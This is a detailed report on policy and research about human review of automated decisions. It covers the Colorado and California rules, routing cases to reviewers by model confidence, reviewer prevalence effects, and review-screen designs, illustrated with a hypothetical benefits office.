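Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about, for example, a job, a loan or a public benefit. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

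The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiter's newsletter, quotes the main provisions. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker:

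- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to carry out such a review
- reached a decision that was inconsistent with the output

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. An employer whose manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence.

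If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law applies to the tool, though the employer hasn't necessarily broken it. Rejected candidates must then receive an explanation of the tool's role, and they can ask for corrections and a human review.

Business groups objected to the earlier October draft, which applied the presumption when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw said this would penalise accuracy and give companies less reason to pay for human review.

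Crenshaw is right that agreeing with a tool doesn't show that it influenced the decision, as with the Spanish police and VioGén. But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and the employer knows what the manager read while the candidate doesn't. The adopted text that Staney quotes no longer requires agreement and applies once the manager has seen the score. It therefore covers even managers who disagreed with the tool, although their disagreement helps the employer's case.

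That last kind of evidence creates a poor incentive, because an override improves the employer's legal position even when it is wrong. The hiring professionals in the European experiment overrode often but did not make better choices. The emphasis on independent analysis seems more useful because it gives employers a reason to have managers judge candidates before seeing the score, which makes independence easier to demonstrate.

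The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the later human review to be done by someone who had not made the original decision and, where feasible, was not a subordinate of the person who had. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and automated systems could not assist. Staney reports that the adopted rules keep the ban on AI assistance and require the employer to finish the review within 45 days.

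The statute gives people a right to this review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, and two examples in the August draft suggest how much the review could vary. In the first, a landlord's system recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, but an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence, because running the system again on the same data would repeat the mistake. In the second, a person applies for a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold, and the Colorado Department of Law considered no further review necessary. This kind of check would have passed every Robodebt notice, because the software averaged income as its designers intended.

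None of this has been tested in a real dispute yet. According to Staney, as of 3 December the rules were adopted but not final, and a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

### California's corroboration rule

One of California's two sets of rules, its privacy regulations, also starts on 1 January 2027 and applies only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan's summary says that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that meets all three conditions is outside the regulations, but a similar business in Colorado may still be covered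 if the score affected the result.

SB 947, a separate law about discipline and dismissal, takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output, which the statute doesn't define, must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the full text.

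The statute's weak point is the evidence that it lets the person use. Personnel files, work product and witness interviews all qualify, but so does the data that produced the output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that Amazon's warehouse software counted the minutes a worker's scanner sat idle. If a scanner breaks and the system recommends dismissal, a manager who checks the idle-time log will find that it matches the recommendation, and may honestly report that the data corroborates it. Asking the worker or a colleague would reveal the broken scanner, but the statute doesn't require the manager to ask either of them.

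SB 947 puts the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in such a decision, the employer must demonstrate that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Workers can't sue under the law themselves, according to a legal scholar quoted by SmarterArticles, so enforcement depends largely on how many cases the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors take up.

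### Green's objection, and how far the new rules answer it

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents on two disputed kinds of risk assessment, including the child protection tool in Allegheny County.

These policies let governments use an algorithm on condition that somebody oversees it. Green reads most of the research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do the oversight the policies expect, and so argues that the condition makes a faulty system look acceptable without correcting its faults. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes onto junior staff, in Green's view.

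Green proposes that governments move the main safeguard from the individual decision to the institution, rather than abandon human oversight or ban algorithms. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a person overseeing it. The agency would then publish its justification, and could not start using the system until the public had reviewed and approved it.

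In Robodebt, someone who had to justify dividing annual income by 26 might have noticed that many people on benefits work for only part of the year.

Regulators can now answer Green by specifying what a review involves and checking whether it happens, an approach that was less developed when Green wrote. The recruitment findings support both sides. The ICO could tell real involvement from rubber-stamping, so an outsider can check the condition. But most of the employers had been using automated decisions while believing that a manager's click made the decisions human, which is the false security Green describes.

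Green's reading of the research also seems too pessimistic, given the child protection results from Allegheny County and Colorado. It therefore matters whether the new rules require the conditions that seem to have helped there, such as time, independent information and freedom to disagree. One way to check is to compare the rules with the four causes of failure in Poland and Australia.

| Cause of failure | ICO draft criteria | Colorado rules | California's SB 947 |
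|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | No criterion on time | Time reasonably necessary counts as evidence | No requirement on time |
| Targets | No criterion | August draft barred managers from steering the later review | No requirement |
| Lack of authority | Discretion and authority to change the decision | Authority to carry out an independent review | Employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate |
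| Lack of evidence | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | Substantial information beyond the output | The system's own data is enough |

Of the conditions in which reviewers have done well, the rules cover authority best. Colorado's rules come closest to describing those conditions because they also address time and independent information. A UK employer could meet all five of the ICO's criteria on paper while allowing three minutes a case, but it would then have trouble showing that anyone had weighed the relevant data.

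These tests cover how a review is set up and carried out, but none requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. A well-trained reviewer with full authority might satisfy them and still miss most errors. Green goes further by demanding evidence that the oversight works, which an agency could gather voluntarily by testing its reviewers before launch. Institutional approval also has limits, because officials can approve a justification as routinely as a clerk approves a refusal, and approval before launch won't reveal faults that appear only in use, such as the wrong inputs in Allegheny County. The two approaches therefore work better together, with institutional approval for flaws in the design and case review for errors in particular files.

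### What the choice means for the benefits office

The office doesn't have to treat all its decisions alike. The ICO's position seems to allow an office to have people judge every refusal and to automate approvals, provided that it applies the safeguards to the approvals and doesn't describe them as human decisions. With 15 minutes for each careful reading, the main options look like this:

| Design | Reviewer hours a month | Status in UK law, if done properly |
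|---|---|---|
| A person judges all 10,000 cases | 2,500 | Human involvement throughout |
| A person judges all 3,000 refusals | 750 | Refusals human, approvals automated |
| The system decides everything, and 10% of refused claimants ask for a review | 75 | All automated, with safeguards |

The 10% is an assumption, and an office would have to find its own figure. Full automation leaves 425 of the 500 hours for other checks, but correcting its mistakes depends heavily on who asks for a review. If half of the 120 wrongly refused claimants ask, 60 have their cases reviewed after some time without money, and the other 60 get nothing. These reviews won't catch the 80 wrong approvals.

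If a person judged every refusal, they would see all 120 wrong ones before any letter went out, but the office would need 250 more staff hours to do this carefully. With its present staff, it could spend ten minutes on each refusal, or read 2,000 of the 3,000 in full and accept that the other 1,000 are automated.

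## Choosing which cases get a close look and when

If the benefits office picks 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly cases at random and reads them carefully, it will see about 40 of the 200 wrong decisions. Routing is a way of choosing a better 2,000. It has four steps:

1. Score each case by how much it seems to need a person.
2. Set a threshold, using past cases for which the office knows the right answer.
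3. Hold every case that scores above the threshold for a reviewer.
4. Release the rest.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge called Jev passed its low-confidence answers to a GPT model. The researchers found the confidence level below which about a tenth of Jev's answers fell, then used it as the threshold for new questions. On a multilingual knowledge test, passing on the answers below the threshold raised accuracy from 89.6% to 92.7%, while passing on the same number at random raised it only to 90.2%. Because the answers went to another model, we don't know how well human reviewers would have done with them.

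The threshold for a close look determines the workload and the number of errors that get through. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) modelled a scheme in which AI decided which mammograms needed one human reader instead of two. One setting would have cut the workload by 44% but missed a cancer that routine double reading found. Another would have cut it by 37% and missed none.

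*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that classifies orthopaedic cases from clinical notes. It was right in 71.5% of test cases. When it sent 27.7% of the cases to a reviewer, it was right in 84.4% of the rest. Of its 1,425 errors, about 861 were in the cases sent for review and about 564 were in cases nobody reviewed. Sending cases to review did not make the system better at any individual case, so the overall result depends on the reviewers. If they corrected 70% of the errors they received, an assumption the researchers did not test, about 822 errors would remain.

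### When a review is worth its cost

It makes sense to hold a case when the expected loss from the machine's decision is greater than the expected loss from the reviewer's decision plus the cost of the review. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, *q* the chance that the decision is still wrong after review, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. The office should hold the case if

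*p* × *L* > *q* × *L* + *c*, which is the same as *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000, a careful review costs £10 and 2% of decisions are still wrong after review. The threshold for review is then 2% + £10/£1,000, or 3%. The average refusal, with a 4.0% chance of being wrong, is worth reviewing, but the average approval, at 1.1%, is not. If a wrong decision cost only £200, the threshold would be 7% and the average refusal would fall below it. If reviewers were wrong as often as the machine, no review would be worthwhile, however much a wrong decision cost.

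*Selective prediction* means having a system withhold the answers it is most likely to get wrong. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) trace it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. The simplest form of selective prediction considers only *p*. *Learning to defer* also uses records of people's decisions to account for *q*, so that the system hands over the cases that a person is more likely to get right.

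Bondi and colleagues worked with photographs from wildlife cameras, many of which contain no animal. Their model scored each photograph from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal), with the uncertain cases somewhere in between. They tried every pair of lower and upper thresholds on a grid and kept the pair that made the person and model most accurate together without exceeding a cap on how many photographs people had to check. Individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would have raised accuracy to 99.4%, so deferring to people could help even though they were slightly worse than the model overall.

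An office with a fixed number of hours can't hold every case that passes the test. If all reviews take about the same time, it should rank cases by (*p* − *q*) × *L*, the loss that a review would prevent. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) distinguishes the risk of an error from the value of checking for it. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being wrong because two income records conflict, and only the claimant could explain the conflict. A reviewer without the claimant's telephone number might reduce the risk only to 28%. Another claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the file contains a payslip that would settle it, so a review would reduce the risk to 2%. If the same loss is at stake, the office should send the second claim to the reviewer and write to the claimant about the first.

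Estimates of *q* usually come from decisions that people made without AI, and people may decide differently once a system has referred a case to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions.

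Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. Perhaps some took a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not have predicted the condition. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people became more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. An office therefore needs to measure *q* with its own reviewers and its own routing message.

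### Five triggers and the errors they miss

The score in the first step can come from several kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What the office would hold | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | The cases with the lowest confidence scores | Errors made with high confidence |
| High stakes | The claims where a mistake would do most harm | Errors in ordinary claims |
| Adverse outcome | Refusals | All 80 wrong approvals |
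| Unusual input | Files unlike those the system has handled before | Ordinary-looking files that contain a false or outdated fact |
| Disagreement between repeated runs | Cases where running the system again changes the decision | Errors that the system repeats every time |

The stakes of a case affect *L*, but the office can infer little about *p* from them. A large claim may be simple to decide, and the office may make most of its errors on small ones.

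The adverse-outcome trigger does well in the invented office because refusals are wrong more often than approvals. A random sample of 2,000 of the 3,000 refusals would include about 80 wrong decisions, twice as many as a random sample of 2,000 from all cases. The trigger also doesn't need a confidence score, which many rule-based systems don't produce.

Unusual inputs are worth holding because systems often fail on cases unlike those they learned from. But the out-of-date payroll record in the first section's example looks like any other, and irregular earnings were probably too common among Robodebt's targets to seem unusual. Gradual change is also hard to detect one case at a time, so somebody has to compare this month's files as a group with those from earlier months. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model's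 performance may decline when its data changes, even if nothing obviously fails and measures such as processor use remain normal.

Rerunning a system only helps if its answers can vary. Software that applies fixed rules will refuse the same claim every time, but a language model may not. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three small language models answer about 6,100 questions on company accounts, then reran each model eight times on every question it had got wrong and on a random sample of those it had got right. Wang weighted the results to represent all the answers, so they can be used to estimate what would happen if an office held back every answer that changed in at least one rerun.

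| Model | Share of all answers held | Share of wrong answers held |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 88% |

The rule finds most of Llama's errors only by sending nearly two-thirds of its answers to a person. Some 15–23% of the answers that stayed the same in all eight reruns were wrong, depending on the model.

### How far a model's confidence can be trusted

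A language model's confidence can mean several things. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model may do well on one measure and badly on another, so an office has to test the one it plans to use.

Two properties of a model's confidence matter for routing. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It *discriminates* if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Reading the 2,000 least confident cases requires only discrimination, but comparing *p* with a 3% threshold also requires calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that a model stated with 93% confidence came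 true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. The stated figures nevertheless ranked forecasts about as well as a better-calibrated measure taken from the model's internal state. An office could keep such a ranking and work out the real error rates from its own past cases.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% would score 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer. Five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1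 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's most recent models in the test and scored 0.367, with nearly all its answers near 25% or above 80%. Newer flagship models have since replaced the ones in this test, but that result is a reason not to assume that a new release is better calibrated.

Results on other tasks vary widely. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher when the model was wrong. The task was to judge an author's age, and few offices do anything similar. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) had models predict whether they would refuse a request, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came at the highest confidence level. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) used confidence to decide which answers to send from a small model to a larger one. How well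 confidence identified the errors that the larger model could correct varied by task and language, and on one test it was near chance.

Training a model on the task may help a good deal. *PolyRoute* (2026) tested classifiers that sort requests in twelve languages. For one ready-made model, holding the least confident fifth of cases for review raised accuracy on the rest from 77.3% to 83.3%. That fifth contained about 30 of the model's 73 errors, but 17 of the 73 had a confidence of at least 90%. A version trained further for the task made only 20 errors, about 17 of them in the least confident fifth. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an office with a store of correctly decided cases should try further training before it gives up on using confidence to choose cases for review.

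Wang's results come closest to the office's problem because one of the review budgets is a fifth of the cases. At that budget, selecting cases by measures taken from the models' outputs sent 32–38% of all errors to a reviewer, compared with 20% for random selection. In the benefits office, 38% would be 76 of the 200 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the office would find by reading 2,000 randomly chosen refusals.

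The output measures did worse on confident errors, the ones that each model repeated in all eight reruns. They found only 7–25% of these, so the office would sometimes have done better to choose at random. Wang also trained *probes*, simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activity. These found 26–40% of the confident errors and 38–45% of all errors. However, a probe needs direct access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet doesn't have. A probe trained on one set of financial questions also worked poorly on another. Wang tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

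If the office holds only low-confidence cases for review, it will release any errors the system made with high confidence. It can't learn how many there are from the held cases alone, so it also needs to check a random sample of the released ones.

### One threshold and eight different queues

Routing can also change unintentionally. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o in April 2026 to sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight configurations of the model, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer. Their accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

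UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, and Yorke simulated this by flagging every output with a confidence score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the configuration. An office with 10,000 cases a month would have between 90 and 4,100 flagged for review.

With the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, compared with 68.5% overall. A manager who switched to this prompt hoping for better answers would have effectively ended human review, even though the written policy still required it.

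How Yorke extracted the scores may explain part of this. The procedure took the highest probability among the topic codes at one point in the output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. It also covered one task and one fairly old model, and involved no reviewers. But an office could easily make the same mistake with its scores and not notice, because accuracy would hardly change.

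Agreement between the configurations was not a reliable guide either. They all gave the same label to 908 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human ones. A rule that flagged only disagreements between configurations would have missed these 191, which were about half of the cases where the default configuration differed from the human labels. Some of the human labels may be wrong, since a question about a women's refuge, for instance, could count as crime or as social welfare. Repeating the default configuration five times without changes was even less useful, because only 65 of the 1,200 questions ever changed label.

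The simplest protection is to set the threshold by the share of cases reviewers can handle and to track that share every day. This keeps the queue at a steady length, but it doesn't ensure the right cases are in it. The office should also rerun a set of cases with known answers whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the way it extracts the score, and check how many errors still reach a reviewer.

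### Holding a decision or reviewing it afterwards

Holding a decision prevents harm that a later correction couldn't undo, but it also delays every correct decision in the queue. An office should hold a case when *p* × *U* > *D*, where *U* is the harm that a later correction couldn't undo and *D* is the harm from waiting.

Approvals in the benefits office are wrong 1.1% of the time. Suppose the office could never recover £300 of the loss from a wrong approval, and a week's wait costs a claimant £20 in borrowing and late fees. The expected benefit of holding an approval is about £3, so the office should pay first and review later. Holding every approval would delay 6,920 correct payments to stop 80 wrong ones. But recovering money from people who have already spent it also harms them, so the office should count that harm in *U*.

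For a refusal, suppose £500 of the harm would remain after a successful appeal, for example because the claimant fell behind on rent. With a 4.0% chance of error, the expected benefit of holding is £20. A claimant whom the office rightly refused loses little by hearing a few days later, so holding is the better choice. If the decision would stop a benefit already in payment, the office can keep paying during the hold, which makes the wait almost harmless to the claimant. UK law also supports holding refusals, because a review counts as meaningful involvement only if it comes before the decision takes effect.

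These sums are based on a short wait. If the office held all 3,000 refusals each month and its staff could read only 2,000, the backlog would reach 3,000 cases after three months, and a new refusal would wait six weeks for a reviewer. At that point, holding the refusals could do more harm than the errors.

Some organisations release nothing automatically and use the score only to decide the order in which people read cases. This is safer, but a case with a misleadingly low score waits longest. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* notes that brain scans that an AI wrongly rates as normal would go to the back of the reporting queue. Neither of the two studies that tested this arrangement made clear how long such scans waited or whether the wait harmed patients. A maximum waiting time for every case would limit the harm from these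 errors.

### What a queue of flagged cases does to a reviewer

Routing changes the share of a reviewer's cases that contain errors, and people are more likely to miss things when they are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that in the original laboratory study, people found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one and about 70% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and it has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

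Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these added, only about 1% of the images showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. They knew the later session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference, though one might expect people to try harder when they believe the patients are real.

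When targets are rare, the main change seems to be that people want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people became much less willing to say a target was present when targets were rare, but on average they were about as good at telling targets from other items. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Reviewers in offices seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect for them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may indicate publication bias.

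Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the effect. If they are right, shorter sessions and more varied work should help, whereas misses caused by a shift in reviewers' willingness to report a target would call for changing what reviewers expect to find.

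When errors are more frequent, reviewers can also raise more false alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without being told the proportion. They found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% for the radiologists who had read the same images in ordinary screening. But they correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98% in screening. The original readers had also seen patients' biopsy histories, which may account for some of the gap.

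How much of this applies to an office depends on how well its routing works. About 62% of the cases that the orthopaedic system handed over were wrong, so its reviewers would be in much the same position as those radiologists. The benefits office's position would be very different. Even if routing put 90 wrong decisions among the 2,000 held cases, the share of errors would rise only from 2% to 4.5%, which these experiments still treat as rare. The office would gain because its reviewers were given more errors to find, and probably not because they became much more alert.

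A reviewer who takes a flag as evidence of a mistake could still overturn correct decisions. With 1,910 correct decisions in the queue, reviewers who upheld 98% of them would wrongly change 38, while reviewers who upheld 67% would wrongly change about 630. The office can reduce this risk by telling reviewers roughly what share of flagged cases turn out to be wrong.

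## Preparing the case file so that the reviewer forms a judgement

Suppose the benefits office's review screen shows the word "refused" at the top, the system's reason underneath, and the documents behind a link. A reviewer can finish the case in one click without opening a document. If the documents come first and the system's decision last, the reviewer is more likely to have formed their own opinion by the time they must agree or disagree.

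Take the claimant whose payroll record comes from a job they have since left. The reviewer could work through the file in this order:

1. **Source evidence.** On the claim form, dated 20 March, the claimant gives 2 March as their last day at work. The payroll record lists £1,400 for February and nothing later.
2. **Missing items.** The file has no leaving date from the employer and no payslip for March.
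3. **The rule.** The office refuses a claim if income in the month of the claim is above £1,000.
4. **The reviewer's own answer.** The reviewer chooses "grant", "refuse" or "can't tell from this file", and names the document that settled it.
5. **The machine's decision and reasons.** The system refused the claim because monthly income was £1,400.
6. **The final decision.** The reviewer keeps the refusal, changes it, or holds it while someone contacts the claimant.

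By the fifth step, the reviewer knows that the £1,400 is February's pay. A reviewer who started from the machine's reason might find the figure in the payroll record and confirm the refusal without noticing which month it was for.

The office should list missing items by checking the file against the rule, because a list based on what the system received would leave out any document the system never looked for. Under Robodebt, a list based on the benefit rules would have included income for each fortnight, and staff would have seen that it was missing in case after case. The "can't tell" option lets reviewers report that they lack evidence. Without it, they would have to guess, and the easiest guess is whatever the machine decided.

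It is hard to hide the machine's decision completely. If reviewers only receive refusals, they know the decision before they open the file. Adding one approval for every nine refusals wouldn't change much, because "refused" would still be a safe guess. But the office can hide the ground for the refusal, so that the reviewer has to look for one.

### Four ways to arrange the screen

| Design | What the reviewer does | Main weakness |
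|---|---|---|
| Machine answer first | Reads the decision and its reasons, then agrees or disagrees | The reviewer can agree without reading the evidence |
| Human answer first | Records an answer, then sees the machine's and can revise | It takes time on every case, and a wrong first answer may stick |
| Machine answer on request | Works from the evidence and can click to see the machine's answer | The reviewer can click straight away |
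| Reasons required either way | Writes a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing | Reasons can turn into stock phrases |

An office can combine these. The six steps above put the human answer first and require a short reason for it.

Answering first and seeing the machine's answer only on request are both *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person thinks the decision through. Medicine already used such functions, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people seldom weigh each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general view of how good the AI is.

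In one study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Each person worked under two of the designs, and some worked without any AI.

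| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the success rate on questions where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on these questions than they did alone. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

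The forcing designs also made almost no difference across all questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using these designs found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. If that small loss is real, it would matter more in the benefits office, where 96% of refusals are correct.

The participants gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an office that chose a screen by polling its staff might pick the one that lets the most errors through. The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

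### When answering first doesn't help

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, had a less encouraging result. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that the researchers made less reliable in steps. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, and finally to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

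In a study of 48 physicians, one group gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This did not improve their performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, some of that gap could be chance, but it is still surprising because one would expect seeing a wrong answer first to be a disadvantage.

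The most likely explanation is that answering first helps only people who can judge the case unaided. In the final block, the researchers mismatched the audio and visual cues, so the physicians had to form their first answer from conflicting evidence. In the meal experiment, by contrast, the photograph contained the information people needed to judge the case. Participants without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with about a tenth expected from guessing from the list.

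A reviewer's wrong first answer can also do harm if the system's decision then appears to confirm it. This is a particular risk in the benefits office, where there are only two outcomes. A reviewer who wrongly decides to refuse a claim will probably feel more certain after seeing that the system refused it too.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on unaided judgement. When reviewers answer first, roughly,

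catch rate = *u* × *s*,

where *u* is the chance that a reviewer reaches the right answer alone on a case the machine got wrong, and *s* is the chance that they stick to it after seeing the machine's decision. Suppose the office's reviewers read 2,000 refusals, of which 80 are wrong. If *u* is 60% and *s* is 80%, they catch 48% of the errors, or about 38. If *u* is only 20%, they catch about 13, even though they are just as willing to disagree.

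Answering first also produces mistaken disagreements. If the same reviewers would wrongly grant 5% of the 1,920 correct refusals, they would disagree with 96 correct decisions. If they stuck to half of these answers, they would wrongly change 48 decisions, more than the 38 they put right. The office should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to look again before changing anything. Spending another 15 minutes on each of the 86 decisions they would change would take about 22 hours.

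An office can estimate *u* by giving reviewers old cases to which it knows the answers, without showing them the machine's decisions. If the reviewers do badly, they probably need more evidence in the file, or more training, before changing the order of the screen will help much.

The physicians could not have learned from a single file, however it was arranged, that the machine had broken down. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. According to Neely, the researchers favour monitoring by organisations of patterns across thousands of decisions, which no individual reviewer can see.

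### What the machine's reasons do to a reviewer

Several experiments have found that people become more likely to agree with the machine when they read its reasons, but no better at deciding. Giving reviewers those reasons may therefore not help them spot faulty ones.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. In it, 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 real entries to a health competition should advance. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

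Screeners who saw an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The rationale made no significant difference when the recommendation was based on objective criteria, which a screener could check against the entry. When the criteria were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were affected as much as non-experts.

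Mouse tracking showed that some screeners did use the rationales critically. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, people who clicked around more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. This suggests that a rationale can help when it makes a claim the reader can check, although people who already doubted the AI may simply have clicked more.

Greater agreement did not bring better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later account of the experiment covering 3,002 screening decisions, finds that adding rationales improved decisions no more than the bare recommendation did, although both beat unaided screening. In the newest version, Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the bare recommendations improved decisions, judged against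 those of an independent expert panel. Screeners with rationales were particularly likely to follow mistaken advice to reject, and so turned down entries that the panel would have advanced. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a reviewer accepting a wrong refusal that came with a well-written reason.

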